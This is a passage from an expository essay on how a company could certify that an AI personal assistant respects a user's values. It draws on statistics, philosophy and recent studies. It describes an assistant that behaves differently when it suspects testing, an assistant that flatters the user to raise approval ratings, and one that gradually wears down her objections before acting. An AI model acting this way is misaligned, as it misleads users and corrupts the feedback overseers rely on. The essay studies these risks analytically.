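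Suppose the assistant could guess with at most 51% accuracy whether it was being tested, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Then I is about 0.0002 and V is at most 0.02. If the violation rate in tests were 0.1%, the rate in use could be as high as 2.1%, or more than 1,500 violations a year. This is only an upper bound, since a system may have such information and not use it.

Santos-Grueiro showed with a small language model that such behaviour is possible. He doesn't claim that a system that passes its tests is deceptive, and notes that behaviour can depend on the test simply because training left it fragile. He accepts that tests can find violations and put limits on behaviour in the conditions they cover. To tell the two hypotheses apart, he suggests examining a system's internal computations as well as its behaviour, but he doesn't claim that present methods can provide a guarantee.

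The company could also test the assistant in real use by picking some of its past decisions at random each week and showing them to Ana. Because the company picks them afterwards, the assistant can't know in advance which ones she will see. But she finds out about a letter to her brother only after he has received it. The sample also covers only past decisions in the company's records.

### Testing the model and testing the assistant

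Many published tests examine a language model by itself, while Ana uses a product built around one. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe the behaviour of a system in use as:

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model. S is the scaffolding, which includes the model's instructions, memory and tools. C is the context, which includes the users, the task and any human oversight. The paper's example is a model that gives medical advice. One clinic passes questions straight to it, while another makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers and the second asks for the missing facts. Both systems use the same model, so no test of the model alone could reveal the difference.

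Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: the model's training, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a longer interaction, and its performance within an organisation. They argue that a claim about one level needs evidence from that level. They had two trained coders examine 16 existing benchmarks. No benchmark scored whether a system helps users check its answers. In the main group of eleven, only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the system reaches an answer. The coders gave a zero in borderline cases, so some benchmarks may cover these qualities slightly.

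The researchers also compared 180 transcripts from three leading models with four kinds of scaffolding. Instructions to help users verify answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but made no measurable difference to another's. A company therefore can't assume that scaffolding tested on one model will have the same effect on others. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) similarly finds that the values AI agents display shift with the software around the model, but it doesn't explore why.

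Under the formula, the company can still get evidence about B by testing the complete product, which for Ana's assistant would include the filter on her calendar. Her context is harder to reproduce, because no test account has her clients, children and brother.

The theorem about the calendar filter still holds when the company makes its weekly change of language model, but the statistical bound doesn't, because it was based on 3,000 decisions made by the old model. At 200 decisions a day, collecting another 3,000 would take 15 days, and the company would replace the model twice more in that time.

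### What a bounded claim is worth

These objections apply mostly to claims that go beyond what the tests show. Santos-Grueiro regards benchmarks as valid estimates of performance under the conditions they cover, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want to keep evaluating models in isolation. The impossibility results for general checkers don't rule out estimating a single system's error rate.

The company could tell Ana: "We randomly picked 3,000 of the decisions that version 12 of the assistant made on your accounts in May and June. You reviewed them all and found no violations. Assuming you would have noticed any violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate on your accounts in those months was below 0.1%."

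That is much weaker than a proof that the assistant respects her values, but she can use it. She can compare it with the same figure for a rival product, or decide that 73 calendar mistakes a year would be too many. The figure may no longer apply if the company releases version 13 or she changes jobs. It offers her little reassurance about letters to her brother, since few of the decisions would have involved him. For those letters, she would do better to rely on a proof that the software holds back every message she hasn't approved.

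## The user's approval as evidence

The claim about version 12 depended on Ana, who read 3,000 decisions and found no violations. The company might be tempted to drop the statistics and argue that the assistant respects her values because she uses it and approves of what it does.

There is a good case for letting her judge. Arms shares are wrong for her savings only because she objects to them, so it would be odd for an engineer to overrule her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it, which philosophers call the endorsement constraint. It implies that forcing an atheist to pray doesn't give them the benefits of a religious life. The constraint seems too strong for some interests, since a blood transfusion can save a patient who never approves of it, but it is more plausible for subjective values.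 If Ana dislikes opera, an assistant that books it for her does nothing for what she values, even if opera enriches other people.

But the constraint makes endorsement necessary, not sufficient. Dworkin himself discounted endorsement obtained by weakening a person's ability to reflect. A company that relied on his argument would therefore have to show how it got Ana's approval.

### When to ask her, and about what

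If Ana approves an act when the assistant proposes it, she knows what she wants at that moment but not how the act will turn out.

Ana can also approve after seeing the results, when she knows more, but her answer then depends partly on luck. Suppose the assistant sends her brother a birthday greeting without asking her, and he writes back warmly. Ana may be delighted and still think the assistant should have asked. If the company only asks whether she is happy with the outcome, it will record a success even though the assistant violated her values.

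A third kind of approval concerns Ana's own desires. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires about which desires to have or act on. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Suppose the assistant praises Ana every evening for how she handled her clients. She enjoys it and presses the thumbs-up button each time, but she would rather be someone who didn't need the praise. Her ratings show only that she wants the praise. To learn about her second-order desire, the company would have to ask whether she wants the assistant to keep encouraging her to enjoy praise. A year of praise could change her answer, so second-order approval can be influenced too.

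### What one approval is worth

Approval is evidence of respect only to the extent that Ana would have withheld it from an act that violated her values. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of respect after approval = odds before × P(approves | respectful) / P(approves | not respectful)

Suppose Ana approves 90% of an assistant's respectful acts and 30% of its other acts. She is then three times as likely to approve an act if it is respectful. If four in five of the assistant's acts are respectful, the odds that a given act is respectful start at 4 to 1, and her approval raises them to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

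Now suppose the assistant learns to flatter her by introducing each proposal with praise for how carefully she has thought things through. She approves 95% of respectful acts and 85% of the others. Her approval is now only about 1.1 times as likely when an act is respectful, so it raises the probability of respect from 80% to just 82%. It would take about ten such approvals to provide as much evidence as one did before, assuming they are independent. They may not be, because flattery that works once will probably work again.

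Meanwhile, her overall approval rate rises from 78% to 93%. The assistant is doing exactly the same things as before, but anyone who watched only that figure would conclude that it had improved.

Refusals keep more of their value as evidence. A refusal favoured a violation by 7 to 1 before the flattery and still favours one by 3 to 1. But Ana now refuses only 7% of proposals, down from 22%, so the company gets its best evidence less often.

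The company can't calculate any of this without knowing how often Ana approves acts that violate her values. It could find out by getting her consent to occasional tests, then slipping in proposals that break rules she has written herself. Psychologists have run similar experiments for twenty years.

### Accepting the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked the person to explain the choice.

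Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, the researchers put the rate at no more than 26%. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for choices they had made. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

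If people always accept the face they chose and accept 87% of swapped faces, they are only about 1.15 times as likely to accept the right face as a swapped one. Their acceptance is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than Ana's approval under flattery, even though nobody had flattered them.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes choice blindness as widely replicated, including for consumer preferences, moral decisions and symptom reports. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who compared responses for AI training also failed to detect that their preferences had been swapped. Reward models trained on the resulting labels learned the errors, but standard measures of the models' quality did not visibly change.

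However, people may notice more than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 participants judged which of two photographs other people had rated more beautiful. The computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also dilated more after unreported swaps. Nine of the ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

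Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out this sort of reticence. The newer design also made detection easier, because it had more swaps, used no sleight of hand, and gave participants five seconds to look at each result before speaking. Only 24% of participants spoke up at the first swap, close to the original result, but 76% identified it afterwards. At least some people who appear to miss a swap therefore seem to notice it and say nothing.

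When Ana doesn't object to a mistake, the company counts this as acceptance, whether she missed the mistake or noticed it and said nothing. The record is misleading in both cases, but the remedies differ. If she noticed but assumed that the software's choice was better than hers, asking her directly, "Is this what you chose?" may be enough. If she didn't notice, the company would have to compare what the software did with a record of what she chose.

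The experiments also concern choices that matter little to anyone. Ana would surely notice if her assistant wrongly told her she had decided to write to her brother, but she might well miss it if the assistant misreported which of two similar funds she had picked.

### Good ratings, later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI model Claude on its consumer website during one week in December 2025. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Researchers can rarely see a person's values in a transcript, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects:

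- Reality distortion, for example when the AI confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion, for example when someone relies on the AI to say whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, for example when someone lets the AI script their side of a romance.

A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports severe potential in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Helping with Ana's calendar probably carries little risk of this kind, while helping with a letter to her brother carries much more.

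To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline for all rated conversations. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across subjects.

Some users sent relatives or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, but it stayed above the baseline when someone had come to believe something false.

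This reversal results partly from the method. The researchers often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The researchers could also see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, so the rate they found, signs of distorted action in only about one conversation in 5,600, is probably an underestimate.

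The higher ratings also have limits as evidence. The people who rate conversations may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A risky conversation also doesn't necessarily violate anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and some people may be content to have a machine write their messages. The study shows that ratings given at the time did not indicate the risk in this sample, but it doesn't show that a thumbs-up counts against respect.

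Training on approval may not remove the risk either. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then generated up to 32 replies to each and let a preference model, which predicts what people would favour, choose the best. Giving the model more replies to choose from did not much change how often its choice was disempowering.

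### When the system can change the judge

Flattery makes Ana approve acts that she would otherwise reject, but a system could also change what she values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a mathematical model of this problem. They replace the usual fixed reward function with R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both the situation s and θ, according to a probability:

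P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates them at +100. Over three steps, showing them every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 0.

In a second example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then rates at −10 per step.

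Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should aim for:

| Notion | What the system aims for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The most reward, judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | Over three or more steps, it converts Bob |
| Final reward | The best history by the person's preferences at the end | It ignores Bob's original objection, so it converts him even if there is only one step |
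| Initial reward | The best history by the person's preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one; it also makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The best history by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, it allows only doing nothing |
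| Myopic reward | The most reward at the next step | It favours clickbait, which pleases people now and costs their trust later |
| Privileged reward | The best history by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person's preferences |
| ParetoUD | An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have, with no further gain for one set that costs the others nothing | For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

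Asking Ana for a rating after every act resembles real-time reward, and asking her at the end of the year resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues also compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, because people judge the models' responses after reading them.

The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. A better formula may not help, because if we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would think the AI had helped him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not determine which influence is legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

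ParetoUD comes closest to respect in the sense of not violating someone's values. It resembles the earlier rule that the assistant may do something only if every way of completing Ana's values permits it, and it is just as cautious. Sorting her mail into folders would probably pass, since she is unlikely to become someone who would mind. Buying arms shares would not pass if any possible version of her objected.

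### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to set limits on how. One of their limits, which they call reflective endorsement, asks whether the person is satisfied when she looks back:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. D measures her dissatisfaction with the history, judged by those final preferences. D is high if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The most dissatisfaction the rule tolerates is ε. The rule handles regret well. If Ana approves a letter to her brother at midnight and wishes in December that it had never been sent, D is high and the system fails.

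Suppose that in January Ana's objection to arms shares is 8 on a scale of 10. The assistant tells her every morning what the arms sector has earned, and her objection falls by one point a month. In July, when it is at 2, the assistant buys the shares. In December she looks back and wouldn't change anything, so D is zero and the assistant passes, however small ε is. If it had bought the shares without first weakening her objection, it would have failed. On its own, the constraint therefore gives a system a reason to persuade her, the same fault that Carroll and colleagues found in final reward.

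Kanwal and Tran propose other constraints too, but two of them also miss the problem. One forbids a system from increasing a person's factual errors, which the earnings figures don't do because they are true. The other limits conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as her immediate wants and her long-term values. Ana wanted good returns but objected to where they came from, so wearing down her objection reduces that conflict.

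Another constraint, bounded influence, does catch it. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as no assistant, and adds up the gap over time. Suppose her objection would have stayed at 8 without the assistant. The gap is 1 in February, 2 in March, 3 in April, 4 in May and 5 in June, for a total of 15. If the limit is 10, the assistant exceeds it in June, before it buys anything.

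This constraint compares averages, so an assistant equally likely to soften Ana's objection by three points or harden it by three would count as having no influence. It also treats good and bad influence alike. Kanwal and Tran suggest different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor for an educational system, and admit that comparing with no intervention works poorly for addiction. They leave open the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences. The biggest problem is that the company can't observe what Ana's preferences would have been without the assistant.

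### Making approval better evidence

The company could delay some of its questions, for instance by asking Ana about each important act a month later. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that an assistant regularly check in with its user. The regretted messages suggest that asking later can reveal mistakes that ratings at the time miss. But the users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings after they appeared to have acted on those beliefs. Waiting therefore helps most when the influence wears off or the results expose it. It would help little if the assistant had worn away the user's objection, and it can't undo a letter that Ana's brother has already read.

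Comparing users with people who didn't use the assistant can detect its lasting influence. Suppose a trial gives the assistant to 500 people chosen at random from 1,000 who object to arms shares. After six months, 50% of those with the assistant have dropped their objection, compared with 20% of those without it. Because the groups were chosen at random, about 20% of the users would have dropped it anyway. So at least 30 of every 50 users who dropped their objection did so because of the assistant. If Ana is typical of them, there is at least a 60% chance that she would still object if she had never used it. This comes close to measuring what the company most needs to know, whether she would have withheld her approval without the assistant's influence.

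Such a trial can't show that the influence was wrong, because some users may have learned something about defence that they were glad to know. The company could add a third group who see the earnings together with reports of where the weapons went. If far fewer people in that group dropped their objection, the assistant's choice of facts would be the likely cause of the difference. The results would still describe a group and might not apply to Ana, who may be unusually stubborn or easy to persuade.

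Independent advice can help with a single decision. Before the assistant sends a letter to Ana's brother, Ana could show the draft to her sister, who knows the family and gains nothing from Ana's approval. If Ana still approves after hearing the best case against sending it, her approval is stronger evidence, because she would have been less likely to approve a bad letter after that conversation. Her sister's advice adds little, though, if she asks the same assistant what to think. The people who most need independent advice may also have nobody to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of conversations in which users relied moderately or severely on Claude showed collapsed support, meaning that other help was absent, estranged or rejected.

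Finally, Ana should be able to leave easily and take her records with her. If she stays anyway, that is some evidence that the assistant suits her. The evidence is weak if the assistant has changed what she wants, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would also choose to stay.

A right to withdraw also raises the question of what Ana may withdraw from. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order her some. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what Alice wants now, but if it orders the food, her first request was pointless. Ana could face the same conflict if she told the assistant in January never to buy arms shares, even if she asked for them, and then asked for them in July.

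A waiting period agreed in January would be a reasonable compromise. When Ana asks to lift the ban, the assistant stops sending her the morning figures and asks again after 30 days. If she still wants the shares, it buys them, and the company has better evidence than her July request alone. If her objection has returned, the ban stays.

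## What the person would approve if better informed

A waiting period gives Ana time to reconsider but no new information. Suppose she stopped speaking to her brother because she believes he took money from their mother during her last illness. While searching old mail for a tax form, the assistant finds bank letters suggesting he was paying for their mother's care. It drafts a letter of reconciliation to him, and the company's software predicts that Ana would approve it if she were fully informed. She has seen neither the bank letters nor the draft.

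If the prediction is right, her objection to writing rests on a mistake. The company might then prefer to judge the assistant by her idealised endorsement, meaning the approval she would give under stated better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) supports this with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

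The philosopher David Enoch objects that people who think values depend on attitudes have no good reason to improve the attitudes first. We charge a watch's batteries because the watch might otherwise fail to show the correct time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that there are independent facts about what the options are like. A careful taste tester has people cleanse their palates between ice creams so that they taste each one accurately, and needs no opinion about which flavour should win. Similarly, if Ana refuses to write to her brother because she wrongly believes he is a thief, her refusal is not fully a response to him. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply at least gives the company a way to choose the conditions for Ana's judgment without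 looking at her verdict. The company should tell her whatever gives her a more accurate idea of what each option would be like.

### Three versions of a better-informed Ana

David Lewis holds in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) that something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. As Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), to value something is to desire to desire it, the ideal conditions are a kind of full imaginative acquaintance with it, and "we" may, at its narrowest, mean only the speaker. So a reconciliation is a value for Ana if she would want to want it after vividly and accurately imagining what it would be like, even if she doesn't value it now. Lewis calls his theory subjective but denies that whatever people think about value is automatically true. Ana could be wrong about the reconciliation because she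 has never properly imagined it.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the better-informed person as an adviser. Railton imagines a person, A, who gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of their own constitution, history and circumstances, and he calls this improved version A+. The standard is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

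The switch from what A+ wants to what A+ wants for A matters because their situations differ. A fully informed Ana would have no use for the bank letters, but she might well want the actual Ana to read them. But Railton's account is about what is good for a person, which is closer to Ana's interests than to her subjective values. Lonnie's need for water doesn't depend on his attitudes the way Ana's objection to her brother depends on hers.

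Yudkowsky's proposal was for humanity as a whole, but much of it applies to one person. He asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. The last condition can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. In one example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants, since Fred would be horrified by it if his hatred faded.

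The versions could disagree about Ana's letter. Suppose she would still refuse to write after learning everything, because she can't forgive her brother for missing the funeral, but she wishes she were more forgiving. Railton's adviser might respect the refusal, while Yudkowsky's procedure might favour the letter. The company would have to say which ideal it used.

A proof would also have to specify what the ideal Ana was approving. Predicting that she would like every word of the letter doesn't show that the assistant may send it, because she might still object to an assistant that sent it without asking. Railton's adviser could also judge whether the assistant should ask, because she can want the actual Ana to have the final say.

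### One judge for very different lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the whole approach was unworkable. To compare all the lives open to her, the ideal Ana has to know what each would be like from the inside. But knowing what some experiences are like prevents her from having others as she would if she were living that life. If she remembers kissing someone in one life, for example, she can't experience a first kiss in another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

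*Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways for the judge to gather the experience. A serial judge lives the lives one after another, so the earlier lives affect how the judge experiences the later ones. A judge with amnesia starts each life fresh, but may then reach a different verdict in each, and those verdicts have to be combined somehow.

Connie Rosati raised a similar objection in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain kind of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

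These objections are strongest against accounts that require perfect knowledge of every possible life. Norlin points out that they don't apply to accounts that require only that the person know everything they are capable of knowing. Gwern rejects the assumption that the judge must never make a mistake, and reports Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs, with a points system for ties and inconsistent rankings. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that accounts based on informed desires were still the most plausible available, though he thought serious problems remained.

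For her letter, Ana has to understand what happened to her mother's money, what her brother is like now, and what contact with him might involve. That requires less than comparing all possible lives, but a smaller version of the problem remains. To appreciate a reconciled life, she may have to imagine trusting him, and someone who can imagine that vividly may already have partly forgiven him.

Rosati also doubted whether the ideal person would have any authority over the actual one. A person who keeps telling friends about their faults may lack the empathy to grasp how much it hurts. Her ideal self needs that empathy to understand her situation, but she may not care what someone with that empathy wants. Norlin's comparison is that someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would like it. Beaulieu answers a related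 argument of Rosati's in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by arguing that a person's ideals are part of her present motivations. If Ana already wishes she were fairer to her family, advice from a fairer Ana has some authority over her.

According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati also conceded that the informed self can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. Shemmer adds the condition that it must be possible in principle to justify the advice to the actual person, at least through someone she has good reason to trust. He argues that this version no longer fits ordinary ideas about well-being. It fits respect better, because the company could not use an imaginary Ana to overrule the real one for reasons that nobody could explain to her.

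### When learning changes the learner

Philosophers say an account commits the conditional fallacy when it equates how something is with how it would respond to a test, even though the test would change it. For example, if a chameleon turns green when someone switches on the light, its color in the light doesn't show what color it was in the dark.

Suppose Ana wants to hear the truth about the money from her brother. A fully informed Ana already knows the truth and no longer has that wish, so a company that asked the informed Ana what she wanted for herself would miss it. Railton's adviser avoids this mistake, since she can want the uninformed Ana to hear it from him. But the information might also revive Ana's grief for her mother and lead her to refuse every reminder of her family, including the letter. The procedure would then have partly caused her refusal. Railton acknowledges that idealising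 someone may alter what we want to measure, and he calls for a "perturbation theory" to deal with this. He notes that asking people about their ordinary preferences has similar effects.

He also has a partial answer, which is that a claim about Lonnie's interest is true because of the facts about his body, tastes and surroundings that Lonnie-Plus would consult, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. In Ana's case, those facts would include her attachment to her mother, her anger about the money and her belief that her brother took it. They hold now, whatever a flood of information would do to her. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013), a paper from the University of Oslo, surveys several other repairs, including one that makes the favourable conditions relative, and concludes that such accounts can be defended. For Ana, the company could specify that she learns the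 facts gradually, with her sister present. It would still have to decide which changes count as interference, since the bank letters might make her less angry, which is presumably their purpose, or too sad to think, which is not.

The order in which Ana learns things may also matter. Suppose her willingness to send the letter starts at 0, and she approves if it ends above 0. If the bank letters come first, they raise it by 4. She then learns that her brother lied to relatives about her, which lowers it by 3, so she ends at 1 and approves. If she learns about the lies first, she falls to −3. She then suspects that he arranged the bank letters to look good, so they raise her willingness by only 1, and she refuses at −2. In both cases she knows the same facts and has made no obvious mistake.

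Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in what someone would want "spread". He observes that different possible future Freds, all well educated, would probably design different AI systems. In Shemmer's example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. A cautious certificate would rely only on verdicts that hold for every reasonable order of learning, as with the earlier rule about ways of completing Ana's values. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable. Given the figures above, the company could claim neither that Ana would approve the letter nor that she would refuse it.

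### Computing the ideal from a brain

A formal definition might at least make "fully informed" precise. June Ku proposes one in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, as part of the MetaEthical.AI project. The definition assumes unlimited computing power and a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including adults' brains. To attribute beliefs and values to a brain, the AI looks for the decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and gives the most compressed description of the brain's behaviour.

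In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku explains that the method is meant to identify a person's higher-order utility functions, which concern what to value, and that it officially takes no position on what those functions contain. Ku suspects they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together after the person has revised each in light of the other. If so, Ana would have values that she had not yet worked out but that followed from her own standards for changing her mind.

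The structural requirement uses more evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem considers, since two algorithms that produce the same behaviour may work quite differently inside. Compression alone would not be enough, because they showed that simplicity can't distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. The construction still relies on a judgment about what counts as an error. One of Ku's questioners objected that much of what makes a person unique lies in the distortions. Ana's grudge may be a distortion of her love for her brother or something she stands by.

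Nobody has a complete causal model of Ana's brain. In a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says he aims for a definition that is as philosophically correct as possible, and expects a practical system to use heuristics and approximations. A checker could prove that a program implements Ku's definition, but the company would still need evidence that a practical approximation gives the same answer about the letter.

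### Predictions that Ana can test

There can be evidence that a person would approve of something even if she never does. We know that a sugar cube that never gets wet is soluble because we know its structure and have seen other cubes dissolve. The company knows much less about Ana's psychology, and there is no one identical to her whose reactions it could observe.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how anyone could know what an ideal person would want. David, miserable in a foreign country, wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. Would a fully informed David want him to go? Zhuang sees three possibilities:

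- If observers can't tell, the account seems to rest on an unexplained fact about what David thinks is good for him, which makes it circular.
- If they can tell because he already loves music, the value depends on his present state of mind.
- If they can tell only because the informed David would become a music lover, it is unclear why that should matter to David now.

The second possibility is a problem for Railton, who wants values to be independent of people's opinions, but not for a claim about subjective values, which should depend on Ana's mind. Her present attitudes are therefore the company's best evidence. If she has often said that the money was the only thing she couldn't forgive, that is much stronger support for the prediction than a theory that people generally become forgiving when they learn enough.

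The company can also test the software by making its predictions specific. Suppose Ana agrees to look at three things: the bank letters, her sister's account of the quarrel, and a letter that her brother wrote two years ago but never posted. Before she sees any of them, the software records the probability that she will approve the draft after each one. Nobody sends the draft during the test. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

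| After Ana has read | Predicted chance of approval | Her verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank letters | 30% | Refuses | 0.09 |
| Her sister's account as well | 60% | Approves | 0.16 |
| The unposted letter as well | 90% | Approves | 0.01 |

The average error is about 0.09, compared with 0.25 for software that always predicts 50%. But the software could easily have done this well by luck on three related answers from one person. The company could collect hundreds of predictions about other users and decisions and check, for example, whether people approve in about 90% of the cases where the software predicts a 90% chance of approval. If they do, that would support the software's next prediction about Ana, provided her case is similar.

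The software mustn't choose what she reads. Otherwise it could improve its score by picking facts that push her towards the verdict it predicted, and her approval would again partly reflect its influence. Her sister could choose the material, or the company could randomise the order for a larger group. Suppose 400 people with similar family disputes read the same documents, half of them in reverse order. If 62% of the first group and 48% of the second approve a letter, then, allowing for chance, at least 14% of people would give a different verdict if they read the documents in the other order.

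Once Ana has read the documents, though, the company has her actual approval and no longer needs a prediction. The software would be most useful when nobody can ask her, such as when the hospital writes during her flight. Its predictions about letters she has time to consider are weaker evidence of how well it would predict her wishes then. The company could test more similar cases by asking her beforehand about imaginary emergencies, including whether she would want the assistant to act without her.

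### From checked steps to full information

Ana can disprove the claim that she will approve the draft after reading these three documents, but not the claim that she would approve it if she knew everything relevant and had imagined it perfectly, because nobody can put her in that position. If she reads 20 documents and still refuses, the company can always reply that a twenty-first would have persuaded her.

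No finite series of correct predictions settles the second claim, since the next fact could always reverse the verdict. Yet the series might support it if the company could limit the effect of everything Ana hasn't learned. Suppose that after four facts her support for the letter stands at 3 on some scale, and the fourth fact moved it by 2. If each later fact can move it at most half as far as the one before, then all the later facts together can move it by at most:

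1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

Her support can never fall below 1, so her approval is safe however much more she learns.

Ana could eventually turn against the letter even if each new fact affects her support less than the last. If the fifth fact lowers her support by 1/5, the sixth by 1/6 and so on, she is against the letter by the ninety-first. The four verdicts already checked would be the same whether or not she later turned against it. A single later fact could also outweigh everything before it, for example if she learned that her brother had been reading her private mail for years.

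The company could look for those facts by paying someone to find the best case against each letter that a user has approved, then asking the user again. If only 6 of 200 people changed their minds, approvals of this kind would seem fairly robust against what a determined critic can find. The result would not directly show what people would approve if they knew facts that no one can find, or if they could imagine the future perfectly. And if Ana's final verdict depends on the order in which she learns the facts, there is no single informed verdict for the evidence to approach.

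The distance between Ana and her ideal self therefore matters as much as the predicted verdict. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if the person would readily agree after an explanation, medium if she would first need extended education and argument, and long if her present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. He thinks people should stay within the short distance in everyday life, and if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He doesn't simply extend this rule to a powerful AI, because he thinks a genie that explains why a wish is fatal and then grants it anyway has not helped. But he would have such an AI give more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its positive instructions.

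A prediction that Ana would refuse the letter is a good reason for the assistant to hold it back, even if the prediction is uncertain. A prediction that she would approve is a reason to show her the bank letters and the draft. If she reads them and says no, the company can't certify the letter by appealing to what she would say if she knew even more.

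## How certificates are built and judged in practice

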